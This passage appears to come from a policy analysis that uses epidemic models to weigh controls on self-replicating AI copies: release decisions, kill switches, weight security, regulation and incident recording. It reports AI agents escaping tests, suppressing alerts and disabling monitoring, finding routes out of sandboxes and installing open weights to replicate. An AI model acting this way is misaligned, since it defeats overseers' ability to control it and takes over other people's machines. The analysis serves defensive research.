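The evidence from epidemiology is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues compared reducing everybody's transmission with targeting high-risk spreaders to get the same reduction in R. Targeting was better at preventing large outbreaks when R was small or the reduction large, but worse when R was large and the reduction small. *Sub-spreading events limit the reliable elimination of heterogeneous epidemics* finds that limiting superspreading reduces variability most when the average number of infections after control is still high. When the average was low, it was better to target the events with the least spread. That result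 concerns variability relative to the average. If the aim is to prevent one very large cluster, the case for stopping the busiest copies looks fairly strong, at least below the threshold.

### A limit on Code Red

Sellke and colleagues proposed a cap of this kind for computer worms in a study that appeared as a technical report in 2005 and a journal article in 2008. Their cap limits how many different addresses a machine may contact in a period of weeks or months, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise the worm. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline until somebody has checked it for infection, and then its count restarts from zero.

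For the Code Red worm, a limit of 10,000 tries per machine gives the R of 0.84 mentioned earlier. An outbreak that starts with ten infected machines then reaches an average of about 62 in total. Sellke and colleagues give 58 because they rounded R down to 0.83. They also give a 95% chance that no more than 150 machines are infected, which is correct. Their estimate of a 99% chance of fewer than 360 is cautious, since their formula gives a chance of about 99.9% for that limit and 99% for a limit of about 230.

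In their model, halving the number of machines infected at the start to five would cut the average total from 62 to 31. Halving the limit to 5,000 tries instead would cut it to 17, with about a 5% chance of more than 27 infected machines.

The limit also seemed unlikely to disrupt normal use. Sellke and colleagues checked 30 days of traffic from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, when there was no known worm on the network. About 97% of the computers contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A limit of 5,000 addresses a month would not have interrupted any of them.

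That traffic is more than 20 years old, and the scheme worked so well because Code Red guessed addresses at random. Sellke and colleagues left the study of worms that prefer certain addresses for later work. An AI copy could do much better than guessing, for instance by looking up which servers run software with a known flaw. If one try in ten succeeded, a limit of 5,000 contacts would allow each copy 500 successors. To bring R below one, the limit would have to be under ten, which would disrupt a lot of ordinary use. Capping something that every copy needs may still be sound, but contacts are probably the wrong thing to cap for a copy that chooses its targets well.

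### When R is above one

When R is above 1, reducing introductions mainly delays a large cascade. At R = 1.1 with Poisson successors, 17.6% of introductions start a cluster that doesn't die out by chance. With 100 independent introductions a year at random times, the average wait for such a cluster is about three weeks. With one introduction a year, the average wait is nearly six years, and the chance of at least one such cluster starting within ten years is still 83%. If k is 0.1, only 1.7% of introductions start one, and the average wait is about seven months with 100 introductions a year and nearly 60 years with one.

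Stopping only some introductions may barely reduce the risk. If 50 copies are about to get out at R = 1.1, the chance that at least one cluster takes off is over 99.9%. Stopping 25 of them lowers it only to 99%, and stopping 40 lowers it to 86%, so most of the reduction comes from stopping the last ten. Roberts and colleagues describe the same pattern for border quarantine and call it overdetermination, meaning that several arrivals would each have been enough to start the epidemic. They conclude that quarantine is unlikely to prevent an epidemic unless almost every infected arrival isolates.

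Delay can still help, because defences may improve in the meantime. Roberts and colleagues note that a vaccine may arrive in time to prevent a delayed infection. Suppose defenders need a year to bring R below one. With 100 introductions in that year, a cluster would almost certainly take off before they succeed. With ten, there is a 17% chance that no cluster takes off during the year, and with a single expected introduction the chance is 84%.

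Cutting introductions would also do more than delay a large cascade if defenders could wipe out each growing cluster after it took off. Roberts and colleagues point out that the risks from separate arrivals add up in that case. Halving introductions would halve the number of clusters defenders had to deal with.

If R fell from 1.1 to 0.99, every cluster would eventually die out, but large cascades would not be rare. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, about one introduction in 60 would still reach 1,000 copies. At 100 introductions a year, that means a large cascade about every seven months. Large cascades become rare only when R is some way below one, so efforts to lower R should continue after it drops below that threshold.

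Once a cluster is growing and only a shortage of targets can stop it, preventing one copy from spreading still helps most when R is close to one. By the formula of Roberts and colleagues, it prevents about 9.7 further copies on average at R = 1.1, but only 0.7 at R = 2, where other copies would take over most of the same machines anyway.

### Fewer introductions can also lower R

The comparisons so far treat λ and R as separate. But if copies help one another, as in Crawley and Tanaka's main model, R rises with the number of copies running, so cutting introductions also lowers R. In the earlier example with ten joint attempts a day, 1,000 introductions a year keep about 37 copies running at an R of 0.63. Halving introductions to 500 would reduce the number running to about 13 and R to about 0.47, so the population would fall by almost two-thirds rather than half. Going from 2,000 introductions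 a year to 1,000 would make an even bigger difference, because at 2,000 the population eventually grows without limit.

For these reasons, Crawley and Tanaka argue for controlling how many agents run at once as well as how capable each one is. Nobody has measured how much copies would help one another, so the size of this extra benefit is unknown.

A measure that lowers R can also leave resistant copies behind, as the patch did in the earlier example. Cadotte therefore distinguishes suppressing reproduction from blocking it completely. Blocking it completely requires controls on every route by which descendants can arise and go on to reproduce.

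### What would each reduction cost?

If the aim is to reduce the expected total and R is 0.9, it is worth spending up to nine times as much on a small percentage cut in R as on the same percentage cut in introductions. That ratio falls to four at R = 0.8 and to one at R = 0.5. A sensible programme might therefore start by reducing R and move towards introductions as R fell, or sooner if the cheap ways of reducing R ran out. If the aim is to avoid a 1,000-copy cascade and k is 0.1, the first 3% cut in R lowers the risk as much as halving introductions.

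Defenders also have several ways to lower R, and can look for one that is easy. Since R = κq/μ, they can make attempts succeed less often, make each success add fewer copies, or remove copies faster. Reducing κ and q by 10% each and raising μ by 10% would lower R from 0.9 to about 0.66. The expected total from 1,000 introductions would then fall from 10,000 copies to about 3,000.

There is no publicly known estimate of what either kind of reduction would cost for AI copies. The ratio of nine shows how much a cut in R is worth, but without a cost estimate we can't tell whether the cut is worth making. Disease models often have the same gap. Roberts and colleagues measured only the benefits of quarantine, isolation and vaccination, and wrote that future work should weigh the costs against those benefits.

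They give a reason why one approach could be much more burdensome than the other. Without a good screening test, quarantine has to apply to every arrival, including the majority who aren't infected, while isolation burdens only people who are. Preventing introductions of AI copies could have a similar drawback, because restrictions on releasing or running a model affect all of its legitimate users. Shutting down copies affects few other people, but somebody has to find the copies quickly enough to prevent most of the further copies they would make.

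The people who take precautions may also get little of the benefit. Roberts and colleagues calculate that at an R of 1.01, a vaccination has about a 2% chance of preventing the recipient's own infection, and about 99% of the infections it prevents are other people's. They suggest supporting people who lose out by protecting others, for example through sick pay for those who isolate. The owner of a badly secured server is in a similar position, because at R = 0.9, keeping one copy off the server prevents ten copies on average, nine of which would have run on other people's machines.

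## Which release decisions change introductions, and which change reproduction?

Publishing a model's weights probably raises both the introduction rate λ and the reproduction number R, and the developer can't take the weights back. Most measures against AI copies are easier to reverse, and most act mainly on either λ or R.

The entries in this table are judgements, because nobody has measured what any of these decisions does to a population of AI copies.

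| Decision | Introductions (λ) | Reproduction (R) | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Raises | Probably raises, though defenders get the model too | Immediate | No |
| Delaying or staging a release | Postpones | Lowers only if defenders use the time | Immediate | Yes, until publication |
| Offering a model only as a hosted service | Lowers | Lowers for copies that need the service | Immediate | Yes |
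| Protecting weights | Lowers, mainly rare large bursts | Little effect | Months to years | Yes, but a theft is not |
| Limiting agent launches | Lowers | Little effect, unless copies cooperate | Days | Yes |
| Cutting tests off from the internet | Lowers | Little effect | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Customer checks by compute providers | Lowers for deliberate launches | Lowers for copies that rent machines | Months | Yes |
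| Revoking stolen keys | Little effect | Lowers for copies that use them | Minutes, once somebody notices | Yes |
| Patching and replacing devices | Little effect | Lowers | Days to years | Seldom needs to be |
| Early access for defenders | May raise slightly | Lowers | Weeks to months | Access yes, leaks no |

### What publishing the weights changes

Publishing a model raises λ. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without stealing it first, the developer's filters and account bans don't apply, and a person who wants to launch copies can train away the model's refusals.

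R can rise too, because a copy with its own weights doesn't depend on anybody's account. The worm in the Toronto study by Guan and colleagues worked this way. Scientific American reports that it ran on a free model "that anyone can download off the internet" and not on one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Published weights can also help agents that run on hosted models. The Claude agents in Palisade's tests, for example, installed an open-weight Qwen model, and would have had nothing to install if nobody had published a capable model.

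A published model also remains a source of introductions indefinitely. Suppose R is 0.9, a hosted model causes introductions at a rate of 1,000 a year, and its developer withdraws it after a month. That makes about 83 introductions and, at an average of ten copies each, 830 copies in total. A published model with a tenth of that rate would reach the same total in ten months and keep adding to it. Removing the file from Hugging Face would deter casual users, but anyone who had saved it could share it again.

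An old public model may become less dangerous as owners fix the flaws in their systems that it can exploit, or more dangerous as better supporting software raises its success rate without any change to the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets American and European rules, treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound because both this software and testing methods keep improving. The developer of a hosted model can respond if someone finds a better way to misuse it, while the publisher of an open model can only warn people. A test result just below a danger threshold should therefore be less reassuring before an open release than before a hosted one.

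Defenders get the model as well. They can run it on confidential networks, learn which flaws it finds and record what its traffic looks like, all of which could lower R. Whether that makes up for the extra introductions depends on whether the aim is to limit the expected number of copies or the chance of a large cascade. Suppose publication raises introductions from 100 to 1,000 a year, and R was 0.8 beforehand. The expected total before publication was 500 copies a year. No reduction in R can bring it back to that level, because the 1,000 introduced copies would run even if none of them started a successor. But if k is 0.1, lowering R to just under 0.75 would return the chance of a 1,000-copy cascade to its earlier level.

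So an open release could leave a large cascade no more likely than before, but only if defenders bring R down in practice. The benefit of the release is only the reduction they couldn't have achieved with hosted access to the same model. That benefit is probably largest for organisations that can't send their code to an outside company.

### Is one more open model much of a risk?

The best-known defence of open models is about marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the danger of an open model should be compared with what people can already do using closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines. They found that, for most kinds of misuse, existing research didn't establish how much risk open models added. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also considered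 marginal risk and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

For AI copies, the argument works well when a new model is no better than those already public. If ten public models can replicate, an eleventh mostly gives people another option. But the argument works badly for the first model that can set up a working successor, because λ for public weights rises from zero when that model appears. Kapoor and colleagues also noted that open models are different partly because access can't be withdrawn and use is hard to monitor.

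The evidence has also changed since 2024. In 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, left a working copy of itself on a third of Palisade's prepared servers. Supporters of open release can now correctly say that such models are part of the baseline, so another of the same strength adds little. But if people keep applying this argument to slightly stronger models, the baseline rises with each release. Suppose five successive releases each raise R by 0.02, taking it from 0.8 to 0.9. No single release raises the expected number of copies by more than 20%, but together they double it.

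OpenAI's leaders have made a broader case for wide access. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki as believing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society withstand AI-driven disruption. They compare this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. Unlike a faulty car model, however, published weights cannot be recalled. Their argument is also for access in general, much of which a hosted service can provide.

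Anthropic's researchers worry more that small self-replicating models would have "no centralized point to shut off", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. They recommend making systems harder to infect while preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". If they are right about small models, the most important release decision for those models may already have been made, and defenders will have to work mainly on lowering R. Release decisions would still matter for stronger models.

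### What would a four-month delay buy?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap comes mostly from competition, but a deliberate delay of similar length would be realistic.

Suppose a published model would lead to 1,000 introductions a year at R = 0.9. Publishing it four months later prevents about 333 introductions and 3,300 copies, but only once, because introductions then continue at 1,000 a year. Suppose also that defenders use the four months to fix one in nine of the machines that copies could use. If copies find targets at random, R falls to 0.8, which prevents 5,000 copies every year for as long as the fixes hold. At k = 0.1, the yearly chance of a 1,000-copy cascade also falls from 79% to 9%. The fixes matter much more than the delay itself, which would mostly postpone the problem if nobody made them.

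Four months is enough time to patch a cloud service but not to replace millions of TV boxes that receive no updates. The delay ends when the first developer publishes a model of that strength, so one company holding back doesn't help much if a rival releases a similar model the next week. An average lag in general ability also doesn't show how far open models trail closed ones in replication.

During the delay, defenders need access to the stronger model or something similar. There is some evidence that this can help. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* mentions that Mozilla's AI system found 271 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox in a single run. But finding flaws doesn't lower R until users install the fixes, and until they do, a published fix can show attackers where to look. Each additional organisation with early access is also another place where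 someone could steal credentials, so λ might rise a little.

OpenAI released Astra with conditions. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated it as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra. Because OpenAI keeps the weights, it can tighten those safeguards later, which it could not do after an open release.

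### An off switch that works in 35 seconds

A hosted service lets its operator stop a model quickly, at least in principle. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November to manage research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or monitoring system decides to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. OpenAI's public services already had systems for taking models down.

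Noticing a problem takes longer than stopping it. In July, OpenAI's agents continued operating for days. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, so a response that fast might stop an escaped agent before it started its first successor.

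Monitors can also fail. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general said that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Control Room has an advantage here because it sits in the layer that every request passes through, outside the code that individual jobs run.

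Switching off a hosted model doesn't stop successors that run on public weights. If an agent running on Claude has installed Qwen on three servers, Anthropic can shut down the agent but not the three installations. How much a developer can stop by switching off its own model therefore depends partly on which weights other developers have published.

Copies that use stolen keys are easier to stop because the provider can revoke a key almost immediately once its owner notices the bill, though that can take time. Revocation raises the loss rate μ, but R stays above one if copies find new keys faster than providers revoke old ones. Nobody has published figures on how quickly providers revoke keys stolen by AI agents.

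### Protecting weights from thieves and from the model

A developer that doesn't publish its weights has to keep other people from publishing them. OpenAI's governance framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. In 2024 Anthropic planned similar controls, along with decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders (Anthropic, 2026). These measures lower λ mainly by preventing rare events that could each lead to thousands of launches. There is little public evidence of how well they work, because developers have nothing to report when a defence succeeds.

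Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a security level, ASL-3, that aimed for strong protection against thieves who don't work for a state. The May 2025 version excluded sophisticated insiders from that aim. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model. It also reasoned that its main weapons scenario involved large numbers of people misusing a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak could bring about more easily than a theft. This reasoning is weaker for AI copies, because one theft can supply any number of launches.

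A model might also escape with its own weights. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 revision, points out that the original policy was about "containment", which covered this kind of escape, while the revision was only about security. Many controls would hinder both a thief and the model. But a plan designed to stop outside thieves may give the model too much access, for example by letting agents maintain the servers that hold their weights.

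### Fewer agents and no internet

Developers can lower λ quickly by running fewer agents or by isolating them. OpenAI did both in 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then added stricter isolation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training. A two-week pause alone removes about 4% of a source's introductions for the year, or none if the company catches up on the work later. Like a delayed release, a pause helps mainly if the company fixes something in the meantime.

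Isolating models from the internet lasts longer than pausing their training. In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and the company paused the training of its strongest models again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

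OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that these agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It's good that OpenAI found these weaknesses before resuming some of its work, but they show why "offline" shouldn't be taken to mean that λ is zero. Communication between tasks may matter as much as the routes out, because if one agent found a way out and told the others, hundreds could escape at once.

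Isolating tests does not affect agents that run elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reserves containment for research. It relies on alignment tests and close monitoring for models that staff use, and on protections against misuse for public models. Running these models without containment seems unavoidable, because customers want agents that can use the internet. If most agents run in ordinary deployments, isolating tests could remove the best-documented route for introductions and still leave most of λ.

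### Making machines harder to take over

Patching changes the reproduction number, R, and how much it helps depends heavily on whether R is above one. According to CleverHans, the website of the Toronto laboratory that developed the adaptive worm, owners could stop a traditional worm such as WannaCry by patching the one vulnerability it used. The AI worm looks for different weaknesses on each machine, so a single patch can't stop it.

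A single patch can prevent a lot of copies. Suppose a copy can use ten flaws, each of which accounts for a tenth of the machines it could take over. If R is 3, patching one flaw lowers it to 2.7 and the population keeps growing. If R is 0.9, the same patch lowers it to 0.81 and almost halves the expected total, from ten copies per introduction to 5.3. The benefit is smaller if the patched machines have other flaws the copy can use, as many badly maintained machines do.

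For household devices, TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic recommends automatic updates, longer support and an end to default passwords. The UK has already banned default passwords. These rules mostly affect new devices, so R falls slowly as people replace old ones. Internet providers can act faster by quarantining infected customers, whose browsers can then reach only approved sites and otherwise show instructions for cleaning the device. The record of the Mirai botnet is decent evidence that quarantine shortens infections, but not that providers would detect AI copies as well as they detected Mirai.

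Copies that carry their own weights have to move several gigabytes to each new device, which providers might notice. A copy could send the weights slowly to avoid attention, but it would then start fewer successors in its lifetime, so monitoring can lower R even if it detects no transfers.

Customer checks by compute providers would affect copies that rent machines and people who rent machines to launch copies. They would not affect copies running on machines they have broken into. The evidence for these checks is almost entirely speculative. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a scenario based on *AI 2027*, governments require thorough identity checks in early 2027, when hundreds of thousands of copies are already running. Cloud companies resist because they profit from renting to copies, and many copies get around the checks with stolen identities, bribes or hacking. The scenario may exaggerate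 how easy that would be, but it is right that checks are more useful while few copies exist, before there is a market for ways around them.

### Have companies dropped their self-replication thresholds?

Live in the Future argues that companies loosened their rules on self-replication while models were getting much better at it. The companies' documents support the claim that they loosened the rules, but the dates don't fit the claimed timing.

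Anthropic's 2023 policy made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", reached when a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. At the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have the ASL-3 security standard nearly or fully in place, report on its progress and begin further tests. The company explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought the abilities in question required ASL-3. According to Live in the Future, Anthropic removed self-replication from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely in February 2026, but it had stopped being an automatic trigger 16 months earlier.

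OpenAI made a similar change that April in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It had previously tracked replication as part of "Model Autonomy". The new version moved replication to "Research Categories", on the grounds that OpenAI's understanding of the threat wasn't mature enough. These categories have no threshold that blocks a release. The framework lists making replication a tracked category with its own thresholds as a possible response.

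Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version no longer included it.

All three companies removed or downgraded a threshold before May 2025, when Anthropic released the model that succeeded in 6% of Palisade's runs. The rise to 81% came later, so it didn't prompt these changes, but it does raise the question of whether the companies should have restored the thresholds. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had already objected that autonomy was emerging quickly and that companies shouldn't defend only against dangers they can describe in detail.

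The downgrade leaves a smaller gap at OpenAI than it appears to. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers only severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from the tracked categories, which include cybersecurity. A model that spreads by breaking into servers would probably reach the cybersecurity threshold first, as Astra did. The gap is widest for a copy that rents machines with money it has earned or received, since it may not need to hack anything. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so its treatment of replication may change again.

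### Does any rule count introductions across developers?

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes loss of control among the risks developers should assess for their most capable models, and lists self-replication as one way it could happen. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy the Code, and the framework has a nearly identical passage that leaves out self-replication. But its highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to self-replication. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

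California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework follows the law in defining these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in "a single incident". That definition can miss damage that adds up across incidents. Suppose 1,000 separate introductions each lead to a cluster that causes $2 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, but each incident is far below the threshold.

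The laws also select models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's law applies above 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes a systemic risk above 10^25. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 620 trillion tokens of training data to reach California's threshold, far more than developers are known to have used. Yet a model of that size completed Palisade's four-country chain. Live in the Future proposes making it compulsory to publish replication tests for models above a certain number of parameters, which could also miss small models that can replicate. A small model that can run on many machines may be more likely to spread than a large one that needs a data centre.

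Company frameworks go a little further towards adding risks up. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, but these cover only one developer. Its 2025 policy shows how the reasoning can go wrong with several developers. Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

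Suppose ten developers each cause 100 introductions a year, with R at 0.9 and k at 0.1. Together they create a 79% chance of at least one 1,000-copy cascade. If one developer stopped causing introductions, the chance would still be 75%. Each developer can therefore correctly make the same marginal-risk argument that is made for open models, that it adds only about four percentage points, even though the ten together create the whole 79%.

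Similarly, the EU Code exempts a model from the Code's security commitments if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable one. This is sensible for a single model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But one open release can reduce what every developer of a weaker model has to protect.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI covers repeated incidents, but only at one company. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and warns that their scope and frequency will increase. He argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, and the Associated Press reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

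State incident reports may come closest to a common count. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee them. California already collects such reports, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous yearly summary covering all developers. But California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The total might therefore leave out a copy that escaped and started two successors but did no physical harm.

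## How could observed clusters show that reproduction is nearing the threshold?

Even clusters that do no harm are worth recording, because a good record of many small ones would show roughly how close R is to one. The mean cluster size is 1/(1 − R), and it is also the number of copies divided by the number of introductions. Setting the two equal gives

R = 1 − introductions/all copies

Suppose 50 clusters have ended and they contained 200 copies in total. The mean size is four, so R is about 0.75. Counting successors gives the same answer, since 150 of the 200 copies were successors, which is 0.75 per copy.

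The formula always gives a figure below one, even when R is 1.1, so anyone using it also has to track clusters that are still running.

Fifty clusters give only a rough estimate of R. For an estimate of 0.75, the cluster-size formulas give a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.88 if the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution. If that number varies much more between copies (k = 0.1), the interval is 0.48 to 1.23, so R could already be above the threshold. Estimating an R of 0.9 to within 0.05 would take about 140 finished clusters in the Poisson case and about 1,400 with k = 0.1.

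### Measles in Iran

Health authorities have this problem with diseases they have nearly eliminated but that keep arriving from abroad. Piri, Karami and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran*, studied 759 cases in 153 outbreaks from 2014 to 2016. Of these cases, 157 were caught abroad, which gives an R of 1 − 157/759, or 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.86. The sizes of the outbreaks gave 0.83 (0.68 to 0.97), and the number of generations they lasted gave 0.76 (0.54 to 0.90). One passage in the paper swaps the first two intervals, but the abstract and table both match the figures given here.

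All three intervals are below one, which is what the authorities wanted to know, but they are wide. An R of 0.68 means about three cases per importation on average, and an R of 0.97 means about 33.

The trend was even less clear. The estimate of R based on the share of imported cases rose toward the threshold, from 0.76 in 2014 to 0.79 in 2015 and 0.89 in 2016. The estimate based on outbreak sizes rose from 0.72 to 0.85, then fell to 0.69. These changes are weak evidence of a trend because there were only 79 cases in 2016, nine of them imported.

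Another difficulty was that 29 outbreaks, most of them single cases, had no known source. If each began with an unrecorded importation, the first estimate would fall from 0.79 to 0.75. Investigators would have the same trouble if they found an AI copy running on a server and didn't know who or what had started it.

### One surprisingly large cluster

A single cluster can also be a warning if it is too large for the assumed R. *Characterizing the Transmission Potential of Zoonotic Infections from Minor Outbreaks* (Kucharski and Edmunds, 2015) calls an outbreak anomalously large if its model gives it a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. The model divides people into those under 20 and those over 20, and each group has more contact with its own members. With an R of 0.7 and a first case under 20, a chain of eight was unusual if all the later cases were adults, but not if some were children. For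 AI copies, the model could use type of machine in place of age.

Kucharski and Edmunds applied the model to 42 clusters of MERS, a respiratory disease, with 110 cases in total. The simple formula gives a reproduction number (R) of 0.62, close to the 0.63 in earlier work that ignored age. They estimated 0.73 (0.54 to 0.96), because one cluster of 26 cases consisted entirely of adults and would be very unlikely at a lower R. When they allowed for clusters that might still be growing, the estimate rose to 0.77 and the top of the interval to 1.03.

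How large is surprising depends heavily on k, which nobody knows for AI copies. These are the sizes that fewer than 1 in 1,000 clusters would reach, calculated from the same formulas as before:

| R | Poisson successors | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 copies | about 65 copies |
| 0.9 | about 370 copies | about 1,300 copies |

A cluster of 50 copies would be strong evidence against an R of 0.5 in the Poisson case, but it wouldn't be anomalous with k = 0.1.

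Looking at many clusters also produces false alarms. Among 1,000 clusters, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes a 1-in-1,000 alarm threshold even if R hasn't changed. A stricter alarm threshold would avoid some false alarms but miss more real changes. *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* describes this trade-off for mumps, where the chosen threshold gave a fairly large number of false alarms before a real outbreak in 2004. People who get many false alarms may start to ignore them.

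### Gaps in the record

Missing data can make the estimate too high or too low. If the 50 clusters with 200 copies in the earlier example left out another 50 clusters of one copy each that nobody noticed, the complete record would have 100 clusters and 250 copies. R would then be 0.6, so the estimate of 0.75 would be too high.

Lost links have the opposite effect. If investigators can't connect 25 of the 200 copies to their parents, each of those 25 looks like a new introduction. They would then count 75 clusters and estimate R at about 0.63 instead of 0.75.

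Missing some successors also lowers the estimate of R. Suppose R is 0.9 and investigators see every introduction but find only one successor in five. The average cluster then appears to have 2.8 copies instead of ten, and the formula gives an R of 0.64. *Downgrading disease transmission risk estimates using terminal importations* corrects for this by adding up the probabilities of all the true cluster sizes that could produce the observed one. For example, five known cases could come from an outbreak of five, of six with one missed, or of seven with two missed.

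Investigating detected cases can also make R look higher than it is. Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, considered a disease with an R of 0.7 where doctors notice 1% of cases, but each case they notice leads investigators to the whole cluster. Investigators are then much more likely to find large clusters, so the clusters they find average 18.3 cases, against 3.3 for all clusters. Applied to the clusters they find, the simple formula would give an R of 0.95.

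One way to estimate R is to take only the first case detected in each cluster and check whether that person caught the disease from an animal. If detection is rare, R is about one minus the share of these first cases infected by animals. If detecting a case doesn't lead to a wider investigation, the calculation can include all detected cases, without identifying which cluster each belongs to. This works even if most cases go undetected, as long as every case is equally likely to be detected.

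Observers are probably more likely to notice an introduction of an AI copy than the copies that descend from it. For example, a laboratory with transcripts could see an agent leave its own test, while that agent's successor on a television box might go unnoticed. Introductions would then make up too large a share of the record, and the estimate of R would be too low.

Comparing the two methods can at least show that some data may be missing. In the H7N9 bird flu outbreak in China in 2013, 23% of patients reported no contact with poultry, which suggests an R of about 0.23. But clusters were extremely rare, which suggests an R close to zero. *Transmission potential of influenza A/H7N9, February to May 2013, China* says that information on infections without symptoms could reconcile the two estimates, since people who never felt ill might have carried the virus between patients who seemed unconnected.

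### Rabid dogs in Bangui

Investigators often don't know which case caused which, so they have to work out the clusters afterwards. *A graph-based evidence synthesis approach to detecting outbreak clusters* (Cori, Nouvellet and colleagues, 2018) does this for 123 rabid dogs found in the capital of the Central African Republic between 2003 and 2012, using when and where each dog was found and the genetic sequence of its virus.

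The rabies study linked two dogs only if their cases were close enough in time, distance and genetic sequence. The cutoffs depended on how rabies usually spreads and on how many undetected cases might lie between two known ones. No single kind of data was enough. Location alone put all the dogs in one cluster, and timing alone gave three. All three kinds of data together gave 23 clusters, of which 16 were single dogs and one had 75.

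The simple formula gives an R of 0.81 for these clusters. Cori and colleagues assumed that the records included only 20% of rabid dogs, and they used a method that allowed for both missing cases in known clusters and entirely missed clusters. They obtained an R of 0.92 (interval 0.85 to 1.01). They also estimated that about five infected dogs a year brought rabies into the city and that about half of the resulting outbreaks went entirely undetected.

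The estimate of R depends heavily on the assumed 20%. R fell to 0.41 when they assumed 50% and a stricter rule for linking dogs, and rose to 0.98 with 10% and a looser rule. Their method also assumes that the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, and they warn that superspreading would probably make it underestimate R.

Mutations are the most useful clue for tracing how a virus spread, but investigators tracing AI copies would lack them, because every copy of a published model can have identical weights. They would have to use details that change between generations, such as the notes that copies inherited in one of Anthropic's tests, along with stolen credentials, network addresses and start times.

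### What an incident report should record

It would be far easier to record the family tree as it grows. Estimating R and k properly takes at least these details for each copy:

| Detail | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Estimating R separately for each model |
| How the copy started | Telling introductions from successors |
| Parent, if it had one | Joining copies into clusters |
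| Start and end times | Excluding unfinished clusters and measuring losses |
| Number of successors | Estimating k as well as R |
| Other copies running at the time | Checking whether copies help one another |

A new model could have a different R, so the version matters, but dividing the record by version leaves fewer clusters for each estimate. Cauchemez and colleagues had this problem with a new variant of swine flu in the United States. Pigs had infected the first known case in three of its six clusters, compared with 17 of 21 for older variants. The estimates of R were 0.5 for the new variant and 0.2 for the older ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

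A rising total is a poor substitute for these details. The United States had 12 confirmed infections with the new variant in 2011 and 307 in the first nine months of 2012. Most of them were linked to agricultural fairs, where people meet pigs, so more introductions could explain much of the rise. A growing fleet of AI copies, like the one in Cadotte's model, could raise the total in the same way.

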